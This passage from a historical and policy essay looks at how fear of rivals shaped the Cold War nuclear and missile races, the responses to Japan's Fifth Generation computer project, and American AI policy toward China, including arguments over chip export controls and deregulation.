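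Better intelligence probably prevented an even larger build-up, but it came too late to undo the orders or the political promises. The Air Force wanted 2,600 Minutemen by 1967, and McNamara refused. He calculated that the larger forces proposed by the Air Force and Navy would cost about $10 billion more than his own plan over five years but, in his middle scenario for 1967, would destroy the same share of Soviet urban industry, 79%.

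The Soviet Union did then build a large missile force, with 105 to 120 operational launchers by October 1963, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. Later in the decade, American forecasts tended to be too low. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* blames analysts for failing to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. In 1961, Kennedy's advisers had asked whether an American build-up might provoke a Soviet one, and found the question hard to answer. A mistaken fear may therefore have helped start a real race, but the Soviets had been developing a better missile since about 1958 and would probably have deployed it in large numbers anyway.

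Belfield thinks the missile gap may have brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by about five years. This seems more plausible for stockpiling than for development. His timeline includes a failed American test in June 1957, before the first successful Soviet one, so the United States was already trying to build an ICBM when the scare began.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

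In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers, meant to draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge. Early plans included machines that could translate languages and hold conversations. Western observers had reason to take the project seriously, because Japanese companies had recently captured most of the market for the newest memory chips. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might dominate the next stage of computing.

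Unlike the Soviet missile programme, the project was largely public. Its organisers presented their plans to foreign experts at a conference in Tokyo in 1981. Its central laboratory started with about 40 researchers, and the government spent roughly $400 million over the decade.

The United States answered with the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the programme and planned to spend $600 million in the first five years. By 1993 it had spent about $1 billion. It promised a driverless vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. It also paid for research on chips, parallel computers, speech and vision. DARPA managers had wanted a programme of this kind before the Japanese scare, so fear of Japan mainly helped them persuade Congress to fund it.

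From 1983, the British government put £200 million into the Alvey programme, and industry put in about £150 million. The programme funded work on chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and how people interact with computers. The government wanted companies and universities to work together so that Britain's computer industry could compete.

The Japanese project built working parallel computers, but they found few buyers. Its researchers had chosen specialised machines and a style of programming based on formal logic, while ordinary processors kept getting faster and cheaper. In 1992 the government offered the project's software free to anyone.

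The programmes launched in response also had mixed results. DARPA's vehicle drove itself slowly along test roads but was far from ready for a battlefield, and the agency cut back much of its AI work in the late 1980s. Alvey got companies and universities to collaborate but did not rescue Britain's computer industry. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL, the country's main computer maker and an Alvey participant.

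Still, the money produced useful research, and governments may fund basic research only when they are frightened. DARPA supported early work on self-driving vehicles, speech recognition and massively parallel computers, and Alvey helped to revive British AI research after deep cuts in the 1970s. Sputnik similarly led the United States in 1958 to create NASA and the agency that became DARPA, and to pass a law to fund science education.

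This is a real benefit, but some of the research would have happened without the scare, and fear of a rival can steer money towards impressive demonstrations on a short schedule. The benefits also depend on what the race produces. Officials who overestimate a rival's computer project may waste money but still get some good computer science, while those who overestimate a rival's weapons programme may introduce a weapon years before anyone else would have. AI could resemble either case, since the same model can help a researcher find a drug and help an attacker find a security flaw.

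### When a false belief can justify a reasonable decision

Einstein told the chemist Linus Pauling in 1954 that signing the letter to Roosevelt was the one great mistake of his life, but that there had been some justification because the Germans might have built the bomb. These remarks are compatible, because a decision can be reasonable on the available evidence even if it rests on a false belief.

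Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 1941 there was a 20% chance that Germany would get the bomb first unless the Allies built one, and that a German bomb would do 100 units of harm. Suppose also that an Allied bomb would prevent this but do 10 units of harm by bringing nuclear weapons into the world sooner. Building it would avoid an expected 20 units of harm and cause 10, so it would be reasonable even though the fear is probably wrong. If the chance of a German bomb fell to 1% in late 1944, continuing would avoid only 1 expected unit while still causing 10, so the original reason for building the bomb would no longer justify finishing it.

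With the same numbers, if the Allies could first find out for certain whether Germany was building a bomb, they would need their own only 20% of the time. That would cut the average harm from building it from 10 units to 2. But if the delay gave a real German programme more than a 40% chance of finishing first, the expected loss from waiting would exceed the 8 units saved.

The Allies could avoid the delay of checking first by building the bomb while they investigated whether Germany was close to having one, which is roughly what they did. This approach works well only if people are willing to stop when they learn the fear was mistaken. At Los Alamos, work continued after the investigation found that Germany was not close.

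Some readers of Belfield's essay accused him of hindsight, because the scientists faced a murderous regime and could not rule out a German bomb. He agrees that they were arguably right to start, and that decisions around 1957 to 1959 were defensible too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* repeats much of his argument and calls the scientists "surely right" to lead the sprint for a bomb in 1942. Belfield finds it striking that better information in 1944 and 1961 did not stop either build-up.

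The missile gap is harder to excuse as a mistake that was clear only in hindsight. By early 1960 the outside panel had seen that Soviet missile testing was slow, and analysts had found almost no launch sites. It was reasonable to worry about what the U-2 hadn't photographed, but much less reasonable for the Air Force to raise its forecast that year from 640 launchers by mid-1963 to 700, when searches kept failing to find them.

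### Cases where the rival was real

A second objection to Belfield is that he chose cases in which the fear was wrong and left out those in which it was accurate or insufficient, so his sample can't show how often people overestimate a rival. The most obvious counterexample is the Soviet atomic bomb, which some Americans had expected to take a decade. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with help from spies in the Manhattan Project.

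In 1949 several leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead in January 1950. The United States tested its first full-scale thermonuclear device in 1952, and the Soviets tested a weapon that got part of its power from fusion in 1953 and a fully thermonuclear design in 1955. Soviet scientists had begun work on the problem before Truman's decision. An official who checked for a Soviet programme would have found one, though that alone would not have settled whether racing was the best response.

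Belfield accepts the criticism about his choice of cases. He replies that he wanted to give a memorable warning, not to show that most races are mistaken, and he would like someone to study which error is more common. He suspects that overestimates are more likely, because frightened people prefer to be safe and armed forces can use a large threat to get funding. In one of his further examples, American analysts in the mid-1950s expected the Soviets to build hundreds of a type of long-range bomber, but they built only 93. The examples make his suspicion plausible, but the same agencies underestimated Soviet missiles later in the 1960s.

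### Would checking have helped?

Belfield's advice fits the German bomb best. The Allies wanted to know whether Germany had a large programme, and it did not. The advice fits the missile gap less well, because the Soviet Union was developing missiles and constantly said so. The Americans needed to know how many it would deploy and when.

Japan's Fifth Generation project was a large national programme with published aims, so asking whether Japan was in the race would not have revealed the error. The error was about whether the programme would succeed, which even its own researchers didn't know. A government in that position has to judge the technology as well as the rival, perhaps by asking engineers who wouldn't benefit from a response.

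Accurate information about a rival's weapons programme can't prevent a race if leaders don't believe it. In November 1969 President Nixon publicly announced that the United States would end its biological weapons programme, and the country destroyed its stocks. According to Belfield, Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons, and partly for that reason built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

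Scholars disagree about how far nuclear history applies to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history and lists common objections, including that AI has many civilian uses, that private companies do much of the development and that outsiders find it hard to detect. Hatz argues that the comparison can still offer warnings. Because AI is hard to detect, Belfield's warning is more relevant but harder to follow, since satellite images can't show how capable an unreleased model is in the way they eventually showed how many launch sites the Soviets had.

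Bluffing may also be easier with AI. The Bulletin article cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily and lead others to spend heavily trying to copy them. A lab that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could do the same to its competitors, much as Khrushchev's boasts about missiles helped persuade Americans to build more of their own.

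## When fear led rivals to restrain themselves

Fear can also lead rivals to hold back. In Armstrong's race model, competitors can take more precautions if their fear of a disaster grows relative to their fear of losing. Something like this may have happened twice during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union signed two nuclear agreements within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In 1987, four years after another period of high tension, they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. But both times they had other reasons to agree, and the Soviets built many more missiles after the Cuban crisis.

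### From Cuba to the test ban

In October 1962 American planes photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for nearly two weeks war seemed possible. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw missiles from Turkey.

Both leaders turned to arms control that same day. In letters that the State Department's *239. Editorial Note* reproduces, Khrushchev proposed further talks on banning nuclear weapons, and Kennedy replied that they might make real progress "as we step back from danger". Kennedy's priorities were banning nuclear tests and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, as saying that the crisis left Kennedy "more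 passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known".

The easier agreement was a direct communications link, or hotline, between Washington and Moscow, which didn't require either side to give up any weapons. During the crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages had taken more than 12 hours to process, according to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013). The two governments agreed to set up the link on 20 June 1963. Drafts had existed since 1954, and PNND, a network of legislators who support nuclear disarmament, says the crisis provided the final impetus. The official account published with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) says the United States used the hotline during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet.

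A test ban required a sacrifice, and the United States and the Soviet Union had been arguing about one for years. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces much of the early pressure for a ban to fear of radioactive fallout. The two countries and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, and fallout from an American test in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. All three stopped testing in late 1958, but a frightening crisis doesn't always lead to restraint. The Soviets resumed in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the Americans followed. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

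Negotiators disagreed most about underground tests, which are hard to tell apart from earthquakes. The Americans first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and later considered 8 to 10 enough. Kennedy was willing to consider as few as 5, but the Soviets would accept no more than 3. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

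Private messages between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963 revived the talks. Khrushchev then accepted a ban that excluded underground tests, an arrangement the United States had suggested in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Negotiations opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty 21 days later (ADST, *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty*, 2016).

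The letters and the timing suggest that the Cuban crisis helped, but both sides also feared third countries. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and he particularly wanted to stop China. Khrushchev worried about West Germany. Rivals may therefore restrain themselves partly to hold back others.

The treaty did more for public health than for disarmament. It ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, and a study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. But the American military chiefs accepted the treaty only on conditions about further testing and monitoring, and underground tests became routine. Those tests continued for three more decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

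### The Soviet build-up after Cuba

Soon after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly warned the American negotiator John McCloy that the Americans would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet force of intercontinental missiles, still small in mid-1963, grew to well over 1,000 launchers by the end of 1970, more than the United States had.

It is hard to say how much of this build-up the crisis caused, because both countries were already working on new missiles before it. The crisis probably strengthened an existing Soviet case for catching up, since Soviet leaders had backed down while they were far behind. They could fear a nuclear war and still conclude that they needed more missiles. The test ban hardly limited the build-up because it restricted where the two countries could test warheads, not how many missiles they could build. The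 superpowers didn't agree to limit missile numbers until 1972.

### How dangerous was Able Archer?

By 1983 the Soviet Union had hundreds of nuclear missiles that could hit Western Europe, and NATO was about to deploy new American ones in response. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its command posts rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war.

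Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders mistakenly believed the exercise was cover for a real attack. Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, argues that newly released documents show the two sides came closer to nuclear war than historians had known. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that Soviet leaders never took the idea of an attack seriously.

The National Security Archive (2025) has published much of the evidence that the Soviets were really afraid. Leonard Perroots, who was a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe during the exercise, wrote in 1989 that a Soviet air army's alert had included preparations to use nuclear weapons immediately. A presidential advisory board conducted more than 75 interviews and concluded in 1990 that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets. In February 1984, a Soviet military journal complained that NATO's exercises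 were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for a large attack.

Miles relies more on East European archives and interviews with Soviet officials. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence recognised Able Archer as an exercise. The Soviet-bloc alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, spent its next meeting on domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said that the exercise had never come to the Politburo's attention. Miles traces most accounts of a panic to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain.

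I find Miles more convincing about the Politburo than about the armed forces. Some Soviet commanders may have prepared for war without their leaders considering a first strike. American intelligence could detect an alert but not the reasons for it, and former Soviet officials had little incentive to admit that they had nearly started a war by mistake. The KGB's archives, which might help settle the matter, remain largely closed.

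### What Reagan took from 1983

For the agreement that followed, whether the Soviets were really afraid matters less than whether President Ronald Reagan thought they were. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, a week after the Able Archer exercise, Reagan wrote that they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. He and George Shultz, his secretary of state, had discussed forming a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. The entry doesn't mention the exercise.

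Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, remembered Reagan's attitude differently. In a 1988 account described by the National Security Archive, he said Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways the United States couldn't let bother it, or pretending to be afraid. Reagan's diary is better evidence because he wrote it at the time. In his memoirs, he also recalled realising that many Soviet officials feared an American first strike, but by then he had signed a treaty with the Soviets, which may have shaped how he told the story.

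Reagan had also watched *The Day After*, a film that shows the destruction of Lawrence, Kansas, in a nuclear war. He saw it six weeks before the television network ABC broadcast it on 20 November, and wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October that it "left me greatly depressed". But he concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. By 18 November he was planning to say that the film showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing".

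Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, credits the events of that autumn, including the film, with "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy", but Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy. Reagan went ahead with the missiles in Europe and, according to his memoirs, ordered faster research on his proposed shield against Soviet missiles. Reagan's diary partly supports both accounts, because it shows that he wanted to reassure the Soviets without giving up any of the weapons that frightened them.

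### What the film did to its viewers

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*. Both supporters and opponents of a nuclear freeze, which would have stopped the superpowers from adding to their arsenals, expected the film to win people over to the idea. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) tested this with random national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. It found that the film did not transform views of weapons or nuclear war, but that opinion moved slightly in an unexpected direction, with a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan. Some people may have been responding to Shultz, who appeared on ABC straight after the film to defend the government's policy.

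Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects by asking about feelings and intentions. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people were thinking more about nuclear war and rated their chances of surviving one lower. They also felt less able to help prevent one, yet were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. This fits the later finding that a frightening message can persuade people a little even without raising their sense of efficacy.

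Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the publicity around it had its own effect. Other news could have contributed too, because everyone in the survey lived through the same few weeks.

The film probably didn't force Reagan to negotiate. Public fear was already falling, and Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982, according to survey data that Powell discusses. Strong public support did not produce a freeze either. Overpeck reports that as many as eight in ten Americans supported one in 1982, though about as many doubted that the Soviets would honour it.

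### Why the 1987 treaty happened

Diplomacy at first declined after the events of 1983. On 23 November, as NATO went ahead with its new missiles, the Soviets walked out of the talks on intermediate-range weapons. Arms talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev became Soviet leader. That November he and Reagan jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by mid-1991.

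Gorbachev's rise best explains the timing. In November 1981, Reagan had proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles, and earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Gorbachev accepted a similar deal, although the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In February 1987, he also stopped insisting that a treaty on these missiles depend on limits to Reagan's missile shield. But this explanation isn't entirely separate from fear of a shared disaster, because Gorbachev later said that the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station had made it easier to imagine what a nuclear bomb would do.

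Economic trouble gave any Soviet leader a reason to spend less on the rivalry. The trouble explains the timing less well, because the economy was already slowing when the Soviets walked out of arms talks in 1983. Scrapping existing missiles also saved little money directly, though better relations might allow larger cuts later.

Reagan disliked nuclear weapons before the scare of autumn 1983. In March of that year, in the same speech in which he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", he said he hoped nuclear weapons would one day be eliminated entirely. He had met the Soviet ambassador privately the month before. The State Department's *Press Release* (2021) says that between January 1983 and March 1985 Reagan's officials developed a four-part agenda for dealing with Moscow, which included arms control. The scare may still have made him keener to talk.

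Reagan thought the new American missiles would push the Soviets back to the negotiating table. If he was right, fear of a rival's weapons also helped produce the treaty. The missiles did give the Soviets something to gain from a deal, though they first responded by walking out of the talks. E-International Relations also credits European peace movements, but these had failed to keep the missiles out. I think Gorbachev mattered most, that Reagan was ready to negotiate with him, and that the 1983 scare contributed less, though its effect is hard to measure.

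### Conditions for restraint

The two arms agreements had four things in common that may help explain why fear led to restraint.

| Condition | Test ban, 1963 | Missile treaty, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides feared the same event | Nuclear war, and harm from fallout | Nuclear war |
| Each could see what the other did | Each could detect atmospheric tests from abroad | Inspectors visited missile sites |
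| Leaders had a channel to talk | Private messages | Letters and summits |
| A concrete agreement was available | The US had proposed a similar ban in 1959 | The US had proposed eliminating the missiles in 1981 |

Of the possible conditions for restraint, being able to see what a rival is doing has the best support. In 1963 the same leaders, with the same fear of war, agreed to ban the nuclear tests they could detect from abroad but failed to agree on underground tests, which seemed to require inspectors. Their armed forces also wanted to keep testing underground, so detection may not explain the whole difference. Visibility is also not enough to produce restraint, since American satellites could count Soviet missile silos throughout the build-up of the 1960s. How much rivals can see depends partly on what leaders will allow, as when Gorbachev accepted far more intrusive inspections than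 Khrushchev had.

The cases also support preparing proposals in advance. Each time, leaders adopted an existing idea, as they did with the hotline, and frightened leaders have little time to devise a treaty. But these ideas had been around for four to nine years, so something else had to change before leaders would accept them.

The claim that a channel between leaders causes restraint is more speculative. Leaders who want an agreement will usually find a way to talk, so the channel may only be a sign that they are willing. Negotiators had discussed nuclear tests since 1958, and intermediate-range missiles since 1981, without reaching an agreement.

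Shared fear alone can't explain the timing, because both sides feared nuclear war for decades while they built tens of thousands of weapons. A sudden scare might explain it better, but more testing followed the Berlin crisis of 1961. The two periods here also stand out because agreements followed them, so researchers would have to examine crises that ended without an agreement as well to find out how often fear leads to restraint. Restraint may also depend on a leader recognising how frightened the rival is, as Reagan's diary suggests, but the evidence for this is largely his own account.

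Kritski and Almeida argue that fear of nuclear catastrophe helped build public support for arms control, and that fear of military AI could do the same. The test ban fits their argument better than the 1987 treaty, because protests about fallout put pressure on governments for years. They also report that American and Chinese officials resumed talks about AI in May 2026. Since neither government can easily see how capable the other's AI is, they might agree more easily to limit something visible from outside, such as very large data centres. But such a limit could move the competition to where it is harder to see, as the test ban did.

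## How fear of losing to China entered American AI policy

During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders sometimes agreed to limits because they faced a shared danger. Fear of falling behind China has shaped American AI policy more often than fear of a shared danger has. Since 2017, officials and companies have described AI as a race with China to argue for more military spending, for both tighter and looser limits on chip sales to China, and for fewer safety rules at home.

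### Presenting a rival as a threat to survival

Securitization theory, developed in the 1990s by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars associated with Copenhagen, helps explain how such arguments work. A speaker presents a matter as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, such as a nation, and claims that ordinary politics can't deal with it in time. If the audience agrees, it will accept unusual measures, such as secrecy or emergency spending, that it would normally question. The audience can also refuse, in which case the attempt to securitize the matter fails.

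In January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement, which linked to a five-point plan for winning. It also quotes Marc Andreessen, who wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance and the West would not.

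A threat can be real even if people have securitized it. The scientists who feared a Nazi atomic bomb thought their countries' survival was at stake, and if Germany had built one, they would have been right. But securitization changes which trade-offs seem acceptable. A legislator who thinks a safety test will delay a product by a month can weigh that delay against the accidents the test might prevent. If losing to China would end American democracy, even a month's delay looks reckless. In Armstrong's race model, someone who says losing would have that result is claiming that enmity is close to 1.

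Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The record since 2017 only partly supports this claim.

### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology companies noticed at once. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in The Atlantic that said the contest with China over AI could matter as much as the space race.

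That year, according to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could compete. OpenAI eventually got billions from Microsoft. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. Altman had used the same comparison two years earlier, when he proposed a Manhattan Project for AI to Elon Musk.

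In 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He argued against regulation, warning that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Congress passed no general privacy law in the years that followed, but it had not passed one before either, so his warning may have made little difference.

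In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, gave official backing to the fear of losing to China. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The commission said that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

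The government adopted much of this advice. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, well short of a fivefold increase. Companies that had warned about China also won military contracts, including Scale AI, which received one worth $249 million in 2022. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

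In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Its official reasons were concerns about Chinese weapons and surveillance, which didn't depend on anyone winning a race to AGI. But some of the people behind the controls also feared the technology itself. Transformer, drawing on a WIRED report, attributes the key work on the controls to several officials, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked for the commission.

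ChatGPT's release a month later changed what officials thought the race was about. Some came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. It holds that AI will eventually do most AI research, so even a small lead will grow until no rival can catch up, and that the leader can then use its AI to overwhelm any opponent's defences.

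Amadori and colleagues point out that the doctrine also assumes the winner can control what it has built. People who think humanity would lose control of superintelligence can accept every other step of the argument and still see no benefit in winning. The doctrine therefore combines fear of falling behind with optimism about control, though its supporters usually stress the fear. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument for spending a trillion dollars on computing power and energy. Soon afterwards he started an investment fund that buys shares in companies likely to profit from such spending. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

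### Arguments against rules at home

The need to beat China in AI became a standard argument against regulation in 2024, during the fight over California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

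The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It is unclear how much the warning about China influenced his decision. His main objection was that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. He also had reason to worry about California's economy, since many leading AI companies are based there and some opponents said the bill would drive them away.

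On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The same day, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which performed about as well as a leading OpenAI model. DeepSeek said it had trained its models cheaply. A week later, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

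David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order, because it had held American companies back regardless of whether China would do the same. But the Republican Party had promised the previous summer to revoke the order, so R1 can't have caused the decision. Sacks was using new evidence of a close race to defend a choice Trump had already made.

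The shock may have had more influence on what came next. Three days after revoking the order, Trump called for a new AI plan, and the government asked companies for suggestions. In its reply, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used competition with China to argue for building data centres faster, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes the company's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

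The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by saying the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. It called for removing regulations, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. Companies had asked for much of this, but that doesn't prove their arguments about China persuaded anyone, because the administration employed several people from the industry who probably agreed with them already.

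The warning that the United States would lose to China failed when supporters in Congress used it to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The House passed the ban in May 2025 as part of a much larger bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Unlike the chip controls, the ban took power away from state governments, many of which objected. Polls also suggested that most voters wanted AI rules even if those rules somewhat reduced America's lead.

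Abiri argues that giving up safety rules to stay ahead is justified only if the resulting lead lasts, the rules would have slowed companies considerably, and the extra speed improves security more than the lost safety reduces it. He rejects all three claims. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

That figure is good evidence that leads can disappear quickly, but believers in the dominance doctrine will reply that a two-month lead could be decisive if it came when AI began to improve itself. Abiri's second point is weaker than he suggests, because much of the evidence that regulation can help innovation comes from environmental rules. A requirement to test a model before release might delay a lab by a week or half a year, depending on the terms.

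### Selling chips to win and withholding them to win

People who think the United States must beat China disagree about whether to sell it chips, largely because they define winning differently.

If winning means building the most capable AI first, the obvious policy is to withhold chips from China, whose labs need them to train better models. The Biden administration took this approach, and Anthropic still supports it. David Sacks instead says the United States wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning its chips, software and models. He would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to build its own. Nvidia, which makes money from the sales, agrees with him.

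Supporters and critics of chip controls both used the success of DeepSeek's R1 to make their case. Dario Amodei responded to R1 by calling for stricter controls, arguing that democracies needed better models than China's. Others took R1 as evidence that the controls had failed, or even backfired. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls were at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

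The US government now both promotes and restricts AI exports. The Action Plan promoted exports of American AI but also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls. The Trump administration later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In January 2026, however, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The Senate had not passed the bill by May. Rendall and colleagues take the loosened chip controls as a sign that the US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race. A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world would probably not sell advanced chips to its rival.

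The fear of losing to China can justify very different policies, so knowing that an official has this fear doesn't help much in predicting what the official will do. It helps more to know what the official thinks the race is for, and companies have a strong interest in shaping that view.

### What state legislators responded to

Few researchers have tested whether messages about competition with China affect lawmakers. Schiff and Schiff (2023) ran the main experiment, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. In late 2021, they worked with a think tank to email an invitation to a webinar on AI to about 7,300 US state legislative offices, nearly all of them.

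They randomly assigned each office one of six emails. The emails varied in two ways:

- **Content:** a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only basic background about the think tank.
- **Frame:** economic and geopolitical competition, or social and ethical effects.

One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The researchers then recorded whether anyone clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

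Stories raised engagement by 34% relative to the basic emails, and expert information raised it by 28%. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the basic email, for example, about 134 would have responded to a story and 128 to expert information. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. They say in a summary for the London School of Economics that the result surprised them, because people who work on AI policy put so much weight on technical expertise.

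The choice of frame made no detectable difference either. Legislators were as interested in ethical harms as in competition, regardless of party, which is some evidence against the idea that politicians pay attention to AI only when somebody mentions China. Offices responded more in states that had not yet passed AI laws, and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

The experiment measured clicks and webinar attendance, not votes. A legislator might open a story about China to argue against it, and in many offices an assistant probably clicked. A frame that attracts no extra attention could still change a legislator's decision after reading. The competition emails also covered economic matters, so the results don't isolate the effect of fear of China. State legislators have little responsibility for defence, and they received the emails a year before ChatGPT's release and more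 than two years before the fight over SB 1047. Members of Congress might respond quite differently today.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, who concludes that the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors have since traced how technology companies used this narrative to seek contracts, exports and lighter regulation. One of the co-authors summarised their evidence in the Transformer article.

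They rely mainly on what China says and does in public. China's central AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The country's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI is also less dramatic than the English one, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

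The table sets out the most important evidence and how someone could object to it.

| Evidence that China isn't racing to AGI | Possible objection |
|---|---|
| The AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it | A government might keep a strategic programme secret |
| The Chinese lab Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI | Chip controls limit how much computing power Chinese labs can buy |
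| The government has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control | The US government hasn't either, and American companies are still trying to build AGI |
| Several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world | The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba say they want to build AGI |

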